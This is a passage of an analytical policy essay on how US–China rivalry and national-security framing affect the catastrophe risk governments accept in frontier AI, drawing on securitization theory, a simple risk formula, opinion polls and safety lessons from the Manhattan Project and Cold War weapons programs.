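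Congress can also end a race by refusing to pay for it. In 1971 it stopped funding an American supersonic airliner although Soviet and Anglo-French rivals were already flying. In 1992 it imposed a nine-month halt on nuclear tests, which President Clinton then extended. Legislators find it easier to stop a program when the race is for prestige, or when the country already has enough weapons, than when they fear a rival will gain a decisive advantage. They can also block restraint, as in 1999, when the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

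American courts have ruled against presidents even during wars. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from running the country's steel mills, which he had seized to keep production going during the Korean War. But courts decide whether a government has the legal power to act, not whether it is acting too fast. The judges in the Anthropic cases, for example, ruled on how the Pentagon had treated one supplier. If Congress paid for a crash program to build superintelligence, judges would have little reason to stop it.

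The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could do more than any court. It could limit training by law, or make testing a condition of funding for government projects. America's current lead is long enough for one required four-month round of testing without an agreement with China. Members will hear that such limits would bind only the United States, because China has no competitive elections or independent courts, and that is a fair objection to lasting limits.

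### How far "no one restrains states" holds

Governments are unrestrained in the narrow sense that no court, ally or treaty body can compel Washington or Beijing to slow down AI development. Yet both have accepted limits before, usually when they could see violations from outside and had little to lose by giving up a weapon. AI currently meets neither condition, because officials in both countries expect it to be valuable for decades and a secret training run is harder to spot than a missile silo.

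Aschenbrenner pointed out that the missile treaties left each side so well armed that cheating wasn't worthwhile. A halt to frontier AI would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because a country with a secret program would have no legal competitors. A halt could be much easier to verify than the convention, though, because training still takes thousands of chips from a few factories. Governments have never had anything so convenient to inspect for biological weapons, and they will probably lose this advantage if researchers keep finding ways to train powerful models on less hardware.

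## How national-security framing changes the risk that is accepted

Nobody can compel Washington or Beijing to slow down, so much depends on how much danger their officials will accept. Officials who see AI as a contest for national survival may take risks that they would refuse with a civilian technology. International relations scholars have a theory, called securitization, of how people come to accept such risks.

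### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory most fully in their 1998 book *Security*. They treated declaring a threat as an act, like making a promise, because it changes what people are allowed to do afterwards. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the parts of the theory, which fit the AI rivalry fairly easily.

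| Part | Meaning | Example from the US–China rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat | Someone with enough authority for others to believe them | Bessent, who said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" |
| What needs protecting | Something with an accepted claim to survive, often the state | American security and rank |
| Which audience must agree | The people whose consent makes the measures possible | Congress, officials or voters |
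| Which rules give way | The procedures that would normally apply | Public comment, testing requirements |

Declaring something a national-security threat works only if the audience accepts the claim. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but audiences have accepted mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights to counter terrorism, not to prevent accidents. Companies can also use security framing, as OpenAI did when it warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

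Scholars disagree about who the audience is. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, gives the example of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public, but Parliament voted for the war and that was enough. Floyd's definition in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* doesn't require an audience. An issue is securitized once officials act and justify the action by the threat they have declared. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, thinks a focus on leaders' speeches misses the slower effects of bureaucratic routine.

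The theory doesn't provide a way to judge whether a threat is real. If China were about to gain the power to subjugate other countries, it could be right to accept more risk to prevent that.

### Going now or waiting

Suppose a government can deploy a powerful AI system now or wait for more testing. The probability of catastrophe is p₁ if it goes now and p₂ if it waits, and a catastrophe costs C. Waiting also gives the rival a chance q of winning, which would cost R. The expected losses are:

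- p₁C for going now
- p₂C + qR for waiting

Going now therefore looks better whenever p₁ − p₂ is less than qR/C.

Let C be 100 and q be 20%. If officials think that coming second would be like losing an export market, they might put R at 5 and accept up to 1 percentage point of extra catastrophe risk. If they think it would mean living under Chinese domination, they might put R at 50 and accept up to 10 points. The AI system is equally dangerous and the rival equally close in both cases, so a change in the officials' view of defeat is enough to produce the double-digit risk that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned about.

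Talk of a race can also lead officials to use the wrong value of q. The correct value is the *extra* chance of losing that one particular delay causes. If China has a 20% chance of ever winning, but a four-month round of testing adds only 2 points to that chance, the tolerable extra risk with R still at 50 is 1 point, not 10. A senator who says that a testing rule means "losing to China" is treating the whole 20% as the effect of the rule.

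Abiri describes a more extreme belief, that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Taken literally, this is very hard to defend. If a month's delay adds 2 points to the rival's chances, losing to the rival would have to be at least 50 times as bad as the catastrophe for the belief to hold even when oversight would prevent a certain catastrophe. Abiri thinks the belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow development a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. If a lead disappears within months, losing to the rival does less harm (R is small), and if rules barely slow anyone, oversight adds little to the rival's chances (q is small).

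### What the formula leaves out

A country that hurries can still lose the race. If hurrying only cuts China's chance of winning from 20% to 15%, only those 5 points of q count, and the tolerable risk in the example falls from 10 points to 2.5. Hurrying can also provoke a war, one of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race. If it raises the chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe by 2 points, those points must also be subtracted from the tolerable risk.

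The possibility that the rival causes the catastrophe has the opposite effect. If waiting gives China a 20% chance of deploying first, and its system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, waiting carries up to 6 percentage points of risk that the formula should include in p₂. This is a version of Tan's argument about two states that each expect the other to deploy.

American talk of taking more risk can also raise Beijing's estimates of q and R, just as talk of winning can push Beijing to race.

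A race involves many decisions to accept risk. A government that accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe with each of five generations of models takes on a total risk of about 41%.

### Speed against "imperfect alignment"

The clearest official statement of this trade-off is an AI strategy memorandum that Pete Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

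Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to approach trade-offs in risk "as if we were at war". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. AI companies must let the military use their newest models within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Thirty days is too short for a full round of testing, so military testers would depend heavily on the company's own testing before release.

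In the formula's terms, Hegseth asserted that qR/C was larger than the added danger for every project, but he gave no figure for either quantity. A tester who finds a fault in one system therefore has to argue that it is an exception.

He may be right about much of what the memorandum covers. One project gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff. An error in a draft report is easy to fix, and staff will learn more from using the tools than from waiting for a better version. But the same rule on speed applies to a project that covers military decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and some mistakes there kill people.

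The phrase "imperfect alignment" is also ambiguous. AI researchers would take it to mean a model whose aims differ from what its developers intend. Hegseth did not define it, and because the passage is about how quickly the department fields new tools, he might have meant disagreement between offices.

The memorandum links the race to a higher tolerance for risk, but that doesn't prove the race caused the tolerance. Joe Biden's October 2024 national-security memorandum on AI also aimed to keep America ahead. But its companion framework banned some uses, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to test high-impact systems, though officials could grant waivers. The two administrations faced the same rival but set very different limits within 15 months of each other.

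### Laws that leave out military AI

Other safety rules exclude military AI from the start. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The exemption ends if someone uses the system for a civilian purpose, and a company that sells one system for both purposes must comply. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defense. It also lets governments exempt work that protects their national-security interests, as long as they respect international law.

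These exemptions are weak evidence that fear of a rival lowers standards. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded national defense since 1949. The exemptions fit McDonald's point better, since routine law can put a whole field outside the normal rules without a leader declaring an emergency or a threat to survival.

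In practice, a government could build a frontier model purely for defense without having to meet any of the act's requirements. Its own officials would decide how much testing was enough. The exemption also gives a developer under pressure a reason to describe a project as military.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies of using a supposed arms race to replace established limits on risk with their own judgment. They compare this with how the United States came to regulate nuclear power, and favor the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr argued that engineers should estimate risks and that elected governments should decide which ones were acceptable. For nuclear power, he recommended a ceiling of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

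The risks in the formula are far above that ceiling. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, one extra percentage point of risk spread over ten years gives each person a one in 1,000 yearly risk of dying, ten times Starr's limit. Ten extra points would be 100 times the limit.

Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West can fairly say that rivalry doesn't force a country to give up limits. But his risk ceiling was for civilian power plants. He thought military organizations gave more weight to preserving the regime than to individual risk, which is much closer to how Hegseth framed the choice.

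### What three governments mean by "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for the effects of securitization in the wording of official AI policies. They collected American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, moved a 15-word window through each one, and scored pairs of words by how much more often they shared a window than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means the words always appear together. Two words that each appear in 10% of windows would share 1% of windows by chance. If they shared 4%, they would score 0.43.

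In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and its closest partner was "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments mean different things by safety. European officials regulate a product that might injure people or violate their rights, American officials a system that might malfunction, and Chinese officials a service that might disturb social order. If so, American and Chinese negotiators could agree that AI must be safe without agreeing on which risks to prevent.

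The American result is fragile. A word that appears once in a text falls into 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15, so its score seems to rest on a single mention. The published scores also imply that the American texts contain only about 2,000 windows, while the European texts contain about 7,500. The American sample includes Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked.

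The study measures which words officials use together, not how much risk they accept. It suggests that talk of an AI race had not taken over ordinary American policy by 2025. The most central terms in the American texts included privacy, education and employment, and none concerned China or war.

### Do people accept more risk when they think about a rival?

The best test would describe the same AI policy to two random groups, mention a rival to only one, and compare the risks each group accepts. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports a similar experiment in which Americans read randomly chosen arguments about an arms race with China. It concludes that anyone warning the public about such a race needs to explain the policy trade-offs.

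The race game that Domingos and Han report in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is less useful here because every pair of players was in the same kind of race. Players had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe after their opponent had done so, but they were responding to what the opponent did, not to how anyone described it.

Polls show a similar response to rivals' behavior. When Gallup asked Americans about developing autonomous weapons that use AI, 39% were in favor and 48% against. Support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. But people can support these weapons as a deterrent and still want them to be fully tested.

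Most Americans do not accept the trade that Hegseth described when it comes to safety rules. Only 9% told Gallup that the government should develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules for safety and data security, while 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported keeping the rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters chose stricter rules even when they had to choose between those rules and the lead over China.

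Wording affected support in these polls but did not reverse the result. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, tried eight versions of a question on oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78% (*The AI Safety Majority*).

Many of the same people probably see AI as a race between countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's view of AI as a competition for dominance. Opinion differs by party. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans think it is important for the United States to be the leader in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats.

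The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China, in which people judged policies whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation in every area, including military AI, where their preference for international over national rules was also strongest.

The public has mostly not accepted that rivalry justifies weaker safety rules, but Blair's example shows why this may not matter much. Hegseth could order staff to carry out his memorandum whether or not voters agreed with it.

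### When AI itself is the threat

Officials can also declare that the technology itself is the danger. In the formula, this raises C, or their estimate of p₁, instead of R. If officials who put R at 50 and q at 20% raised their estimate of C, the harm from a catastrophe, from 100 to 500, the extra risk they would tolerate would fall from 10 percentage points to 2.

Officials' fear of what AI models could do has already led to the National Security Agency's classified tests of the models' hacking ability and to the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models. AI companies also keep their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* stresses that no law requires them to.

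The main safety advantage of national-security powers is speed, as the June controls showed. Some scholars similarly argue that the climate is in such danger that governments should treat it as an emergency, according to Critical Legal Thinking.

But the same powers come with secrecy, and they cover only the faults that security agencies already worry about. Fear of a technology can also make people want to own it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, unexpectedly found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The survey can't show which attitude came first. Still, a government that decides a model is as dangerous as a weapon may keep it from the public and speed up work on the next one for its own use.

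### How a company board weighs the same choice

Directors of an AI company also weigh the danger of going ahead now against the cost of waiting, but with different numbers. In Gan's main case, a month's delay costs a company 2.75% of its expected payoff, and a catastrophe costs it everything. A board that thinks only of its shareholders would accept up to 2.75 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk to avoid that delay.

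A government that puts R at 50 would accept as much risk only if one month's delay raised China's chance of winning by 5.5 points. China is six to nine months behind, so the first month of delay probably adds much less. Even officials who take the rivalry very seriously should therefore be more patient than a board whose nearest competitor is six weeks away. This would no longer hold if they put R far higher or if the lead shrank to a few weeks.

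A board also probably counts less of the damage than a government would. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of harm, its shareholders could lose at most $1 trillion. The board's C would be a tenth of the real cost, so the board would tolerate ten times too much risk.

Company directors are easier to hold to account than defense officials. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. Directors of AI companies incorporated in Delaware have the same duty of oversight. But American courts usually defer to the president and the Pentagon on national security, so a judge is unlikely to ask how Hegseth concluded that slowness was the greater risk.

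Members of Congress could ask him to estimate how much a particular delay would raise China's chance of winning, and what the United States would lose if China won. With the testers' estimate of the added danger, those two figures would be enough to check his conclusion one system at a time.

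## Safety in the Manhattan Project and Cold War weapons programs

A *crash program* is a state project that spends heavily and runs stages in parallel to get a weapon or technology as early as possible. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the best-known example. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ran others during the Cold War. People in these programs often skipped precautions they knew about, but they also developed some of the strictest safety methods in any industry.

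### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. They feared that Germany was also building a bomb, so they pressed ahead while others assessed the danger, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

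Hans Bethe did the first calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than radiation cools it. The three assumed that nitrogen reacts much more easily than it probably does, and still found that cooling would exceed heating at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

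They gave no probability of disaster. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that they left open a "distant probability" of the fire spreading in some more complicated way and that they asked for further work.

The well-known figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton apparently never corrected the article.

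If Compton meant his limit of three in a million, he would have accepted an expected loss of about 7,000 lives in a world of 2.3 billion people, during a war against Nazi Germany. A 10% risk, the low end of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear officials might accept over AI, is more than 30,000 times larger than that limit. So people can fear a terrible rival without tolerating a high risk of catastrophe.

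But Compton could set such a low limit only because Bethe could work from well-tested physics. Nobody has equations that predict whether people will lose control of an AI system, so a similar limit would be very hard to apply. The scientists also checked their own work in secret. Kent argues that society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

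### Fallout at Trinity

Trinity, the first nuclear test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted on that date because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had a bomb. Carr (2021) describes how the schedule affected the safety precautions in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*.

The scientists knew that the explosion would produce fallout. In May they rehearsed with 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material, to see how far it would spread. Three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that nobody outside the area the project controlled would be "measurably exposed". But the army kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready for an evacuation. Two days before the test, the project's doctors raised their radiation threshold for ordering an evacuation to 15 roentgens an hour.

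When a storm arrived on the night of the Trinity test, Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test by 90 minutes because rain would have dropped fallout on people living nearby. The delay made local people more likely to see the secret explosion, so Groves and Oppenheimer put safety ahead of secrecy, but only as far as the timetable for the Potsdam conference allowed.

Three hours after the Trinity explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. Officials had tried to map every household in the area, but they missed the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson a mile from the canyon. Doctors found the family the next day and decided not to move them. Louis Hempelmann, who was in charge of radiation safety, later estimated their dose at 49 roentgens over six weeks, about ten times what an American nuclear worker may now receive in a year. Decades later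 he said that he and his colleagues had just been lucky.

Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, used modern weather reconstructions to trace fallout from the 1945 Trinity test and found that it reached 46 states within ten days. Congress did not extend federal radiation compensation to New Mexicans who lived downwind of the test until 2025.

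Hempelmann's doctors could give advice but not enforce it. After the war, they asked people to stay out of the radioactive crater, but scientists kept bringing their wives and children to see it.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Physicists at Los Alamos stacked blocks of neutron-reflecting material around a plutonium core by hand to learn how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. Shortly before Trinity, Robert Wilson saw a colleague stack uranium cubes to within a few cubes of a possibly lethal burst of radiation. He complained to Oppenheimer but had to leave for the test site the next day and did not pursue the matter. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), he believed that pursuing it might have saved two lives.

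On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working alone when he dropped a block onto the core. He died 25 days later. The laboratory then forbade people to do such experiments alone. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a procedure to a colleague, using a screwdriver to hold a beryllium shell above the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a witness's account in which Slotin offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Malenfant concludes that managers had failed to adopt controls that three earlier accidents had shown to be necessary.

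After Slotin's accident, the laboratory suspended all such work by hand until it could build a remote-control facility. In 1952, a calculation error there caused a burst with five times as many fissions as Slotin's, according to figures in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971). The operators were at a safe distance and nobody was hurt.

Hugh Paxton, a Los Alamos physicist whose history of the field appears in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, attributes the manual experiments to wartime urgency. That explains why Wilson dropped his complaint, but not why Slotin was still working by hand nine months after Japan had surrendered and Daghlian had been fatally injured. The physicists' confidence in their own skill seems to have kept the practice going after the war.

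### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15 (National Security Archive, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, 2014). Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had expected to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fuses very energetically and increased the yield (The National Interest, *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People*).

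Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo test reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. American ships evacuated the people of Rongelap about two days after the explosion. The Navy had moved the same community before the much smaller tests of 1946, but it left them at home in 1954. The ash also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

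The testers quickly corrected part of the problem by enlarging the exclusion zone, and they carried out the next test 26 days later. The larger zone protected more people from the remaining tests but did not slow the program. The United States kept testing in the atmosphere until the 1963 treaty.

### Hanford, Mayak and Windscale

The Manhattan Project also created *health physics*, the profession of protecting people from radiation. From 1942, specialists in Compton's Chicago laboratory designed instruments, set dose limits and had workers wear film badges that recorded their exposure. Some moved to Hanford, the project's plutonium plant in Washington State, where they timed releases of radioactive gas according to the wind.

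Hanford's operators could have reduced one of the worst releases by storing used reactor fuel for longer before dissolving it. The fuel contains iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so 45 more days of storage would have removed 98% of it. In 1945 Hanford dissolved its fuel early to supply plutonium for bombs. About three-quarters of all the iodine-131 that the plant ever released escaped that year, and releases fell steeply in 1946 when operators let the fuel cool for longer. Among these cases, this is the clearest evidence that the race itself made people less safe, because the operators knew the remedy and it required only time.

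Caution also saved time at Hanford. A reactor there held its uranium in tubes running through a block of graphite. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, thought 1,500 tubes would be enough, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plant, installed 2,004. Some scientists complained of excessive caution, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

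In late September 1944 the first large reactor shut itself down within about a day of reaching power. John Wheeler, working from measurements by DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt, traced the problem to xenon, a neutron-absorbing product of the reaction. DuPont overcame it by loading uranium into the reactor's spare tubes, without which the company would have had to rebuild the reactor. The reactor was running with all its tubes by the end of December. Bankoff, who worked on the project, complained in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that later histories had played down the part of DuPont's engineers.

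DuPont was a commercial company, but it faced no commercial competition at Hanford. The government paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and no other company could take the work from it by finishing earlier. Its engineers were used to building safety margins into explosives plants, and nobody penalized them for doing the same at Hanford. An AI company that built comparable spare capacity for safety would give up some of its lead over a rival six weeks behind.

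The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, Mayak, in the Ural Mountains in the late 1940s, under intense pressure to match the American bomb. Between 1949 and 1951 the plant poured its waste into the Techa River, where villagers got their drinking water. It then stored its most dangerous waste in steel tanks that needed constant cooling. The cooling failed in one tank, and on 29 September 1957 the dried waste exploded, spreading about two million curies of radioactivity over the countryside. The authorities moved about 1,000 people within ten days and roughly 9,000 more over the next year and a half. They did not publicly admit to the explosion until 1989.

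Less than two weeks later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in northern England. Britain had been hurrying to make material for a hydrogen bomb, and its engineers had altered the fuel cartridges to produce more of it, which reduced protection against overheating. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding filters to the chimneys late in construction. Others had mocked them as Cockcroft's Folly, but they caught much of the radioactive dust. Within days the government banned milk from some 200 square miles of farmland, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, which the public first saw in 1988.

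Secrecy about the Mayak accident also kept other countries from learning from it. The CIA had reports of the accident within a few years but released some only in 1977, after a formal request. Some of Hanford's waste tanks also held chemicals that might explode, and Congress ordered a list of the most dangerous tanks in 1990, a year after the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Nobody can prove that American engineers would have acted sooner if they had known what happened at Mayak, but they went 32 years without an official Soviet account of an accident directly relevant to their own work.

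### Safer bombs and submarines

Fear of accidents grew as the superpowers built thousands of weapons and kept many of them on aircraft. A crash or fire can set off a bomb's chemical explosives at one point, instead of all around the core as the design requires. A bomb is *one-point safe* if this causes no significant nuclear explosion. The American standard, adopted in 1968, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

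Designers doubted the safety of some weapons already in the stockpile. In 1960 and 1961, while the superpowers had paused nuclear testing, Los Alamos ran dozens of tiny experiments to check them. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The chemical explosives in six of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but none caused a nuclear explosion.

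The military had less reason to control who could use a bomb. In December 1960 members of the congressional committee on atomic energy visited American weapons in Europe. At one base they found German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single young American soldier. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, were developing an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. Some officers objected that a code might not arrive in time during a war. The committee could press the issue because its members had access to nuclear secrets but did not answer to the generals.

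In 1962 a shipyard used ultrasound to test 145 of the thousands of pipe joints on the Navy submarine Thresher and found 14% of those below standard. It did not test the rest before the ship returned to sea. On 10 April 1963 Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, probably after a joint or pipe burst. The Navy set up its submarine safety program 54 days later. Before a submarine may dive to its full depth, inspectors must see written proof that every part keeping the sea out meets the standard. The officials responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement on their own.

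The United States lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost one since, Scorpion, in 1968. The Navy had postponed Scorpion's safety work to keep it in service, so it was never certified as safe. Nobody knows why it sank, so the work might not have saved it. But rivalry with the Soviet Union delayed a correction that the Navy already knew how to make.

| Event | Who bore most of the harm | What followed | Time taken |
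|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford reactor stalls, 1944 | The project itself | DuPont uses its spare tubes | 3 months |
| Daghlian's accident, 1945 | Laboratory staff | End of such experiments by hand | 9 months, after a second fatal accident |
| Thresher sinks, 1963 | Navy crew and shipyard workers | Submarine safety program | 54 days |
| Trinity fallout, 1945 | New Mexico families | Federal compensation | 80 years |
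| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen | End of American atmospheric tests | 9 years |
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Villagers downwind | Public admission | 32 years |

The programs corrected faults in months when the harm fell on their own people or output, and took years or decades when it fell on outsiders, though these times are only roughly comparable because the responses differ in kind. The same hazard externality makes companies race too fast in Gan's model. The families near Trinity were not helped much by being American citizens, even though a government might care more than a company about its citizens' lives.

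### Perrow, Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

Researchers disagree about whether well-run organizations can avoid disasters with dangerous technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system will eventually fail, however careful its operators are, if its parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions.

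A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that did better than Perrow's theory might suggest, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. Leaders there put safety first, and the organizations kept backups, let junior staff stop dangerous operations, and trained constantly. Air traffic controllers handle thousands of flights a day, so they have many small errors to learn from.

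The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of American nuclear forces. He had expected these forces to support the more optimistic theory, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but he found a series of near misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear. The alarm went to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for war. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons and had begun to taxi when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

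The Thule crash is Sagan's best evidence for Perrow's theory. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar there so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a technical failure. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed the radar, which would have looked much like a Soviet first strike to commanders in the United States, so the backup meant to prevent a mistaken war could have caused one. Sagan also found that units had reasons to hide their errors because officers who reported them could expect blame. As a result, commanders often drew the wrong lessons or none.

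La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never promised perfect safety. They wanted to know why some organizations do far better than others, and thought the two theories could complement each other. Defenders of the nuclear forces could add that no accident has caused a nuclear explosion.

The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of the 32 caused one. Some of the bombs did not contain their nuclear cores at the time, so fewer than 32 of the accidents could have caused a nuclear explosion. The record rules out a very high risk per accident, but it is consistent with either a tiny risk or one of several percent.

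The submarine program and the missile crisis fit different theories because the Navy can inspect a submarine in port for as long as it needs, while crews on alert had only minutes to act. Frontier AI resembles both cases. A developer can examine a model for months before releasing it, if competition allows. But once thousands of agents are acting on one another's output at machine speed, Perrow's two conditions, complex interactions and tight coupling, apply, and the people supervising the agents may have no time to step in.

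### What correction required, and how much of it AI has

In all these programs, people learned from errors because someone survived to study them. DuPont's engineers could study a reactor that had stopped, and the Navy could study Thresher's wreckage and sister ships. Most AI faults so far have also been survivable, including the break-in at Hugging Face. But Bravo shows that the last step can be a poor guide to the next, because the designers' error appeared when they changed the fuel and was far larger than they had allowed for. On loss of control, AI developers are closer to the position of Teller's group in 1942, which could not run an experiment to see whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physics settled that question, but AI developers have no comparable theory.

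Repetition also helped make the weapons programs safer. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and the Navy's submarines served for decades, long enough for engineers to apply a fix from one to the others. AI models get far more use than any weapon, and their millions of users can find a common fault in days. But developers may replace a model within five months, so much of what testers learn applies to a system that will soon be retired. Knowledge of methods, such as METR's checklist for detecting misleading test results, carries over better than knowledge of a particular model's faults.

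The cases differ most in who had authority to stop the work. Hempelmann's doctors could only make suggestions, while the Navy's inspectors could keep a submarine in port. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both built America's bombs and regulated the safety of its nuclear industry, and Congress broke it up partly because of that conflict. In AI, outside evaluators mostly need the companies' permission to work, and the White House Accord apparently lets each company choose its own evaluators. At the Pentagon, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can instead waive requirements that slow a project down. The European Commission's power is closest to that of the Navy's inspectors, because it can keep a faulty product off the market, though it cannot stop a company in California from training one.

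The Navy keeps much about its submarines secret, but its safety program still works because the inspectors are allowed to see everything. Secrecy did the most damage when it kept information from people outside the program who were in danger or had a similar problem. After the Bravo test, American officials would not tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash that had burned the fishermen, because the ash's composition would have revealed something about the bomb's design. Japanese chemists worked out much of its composition themselves.

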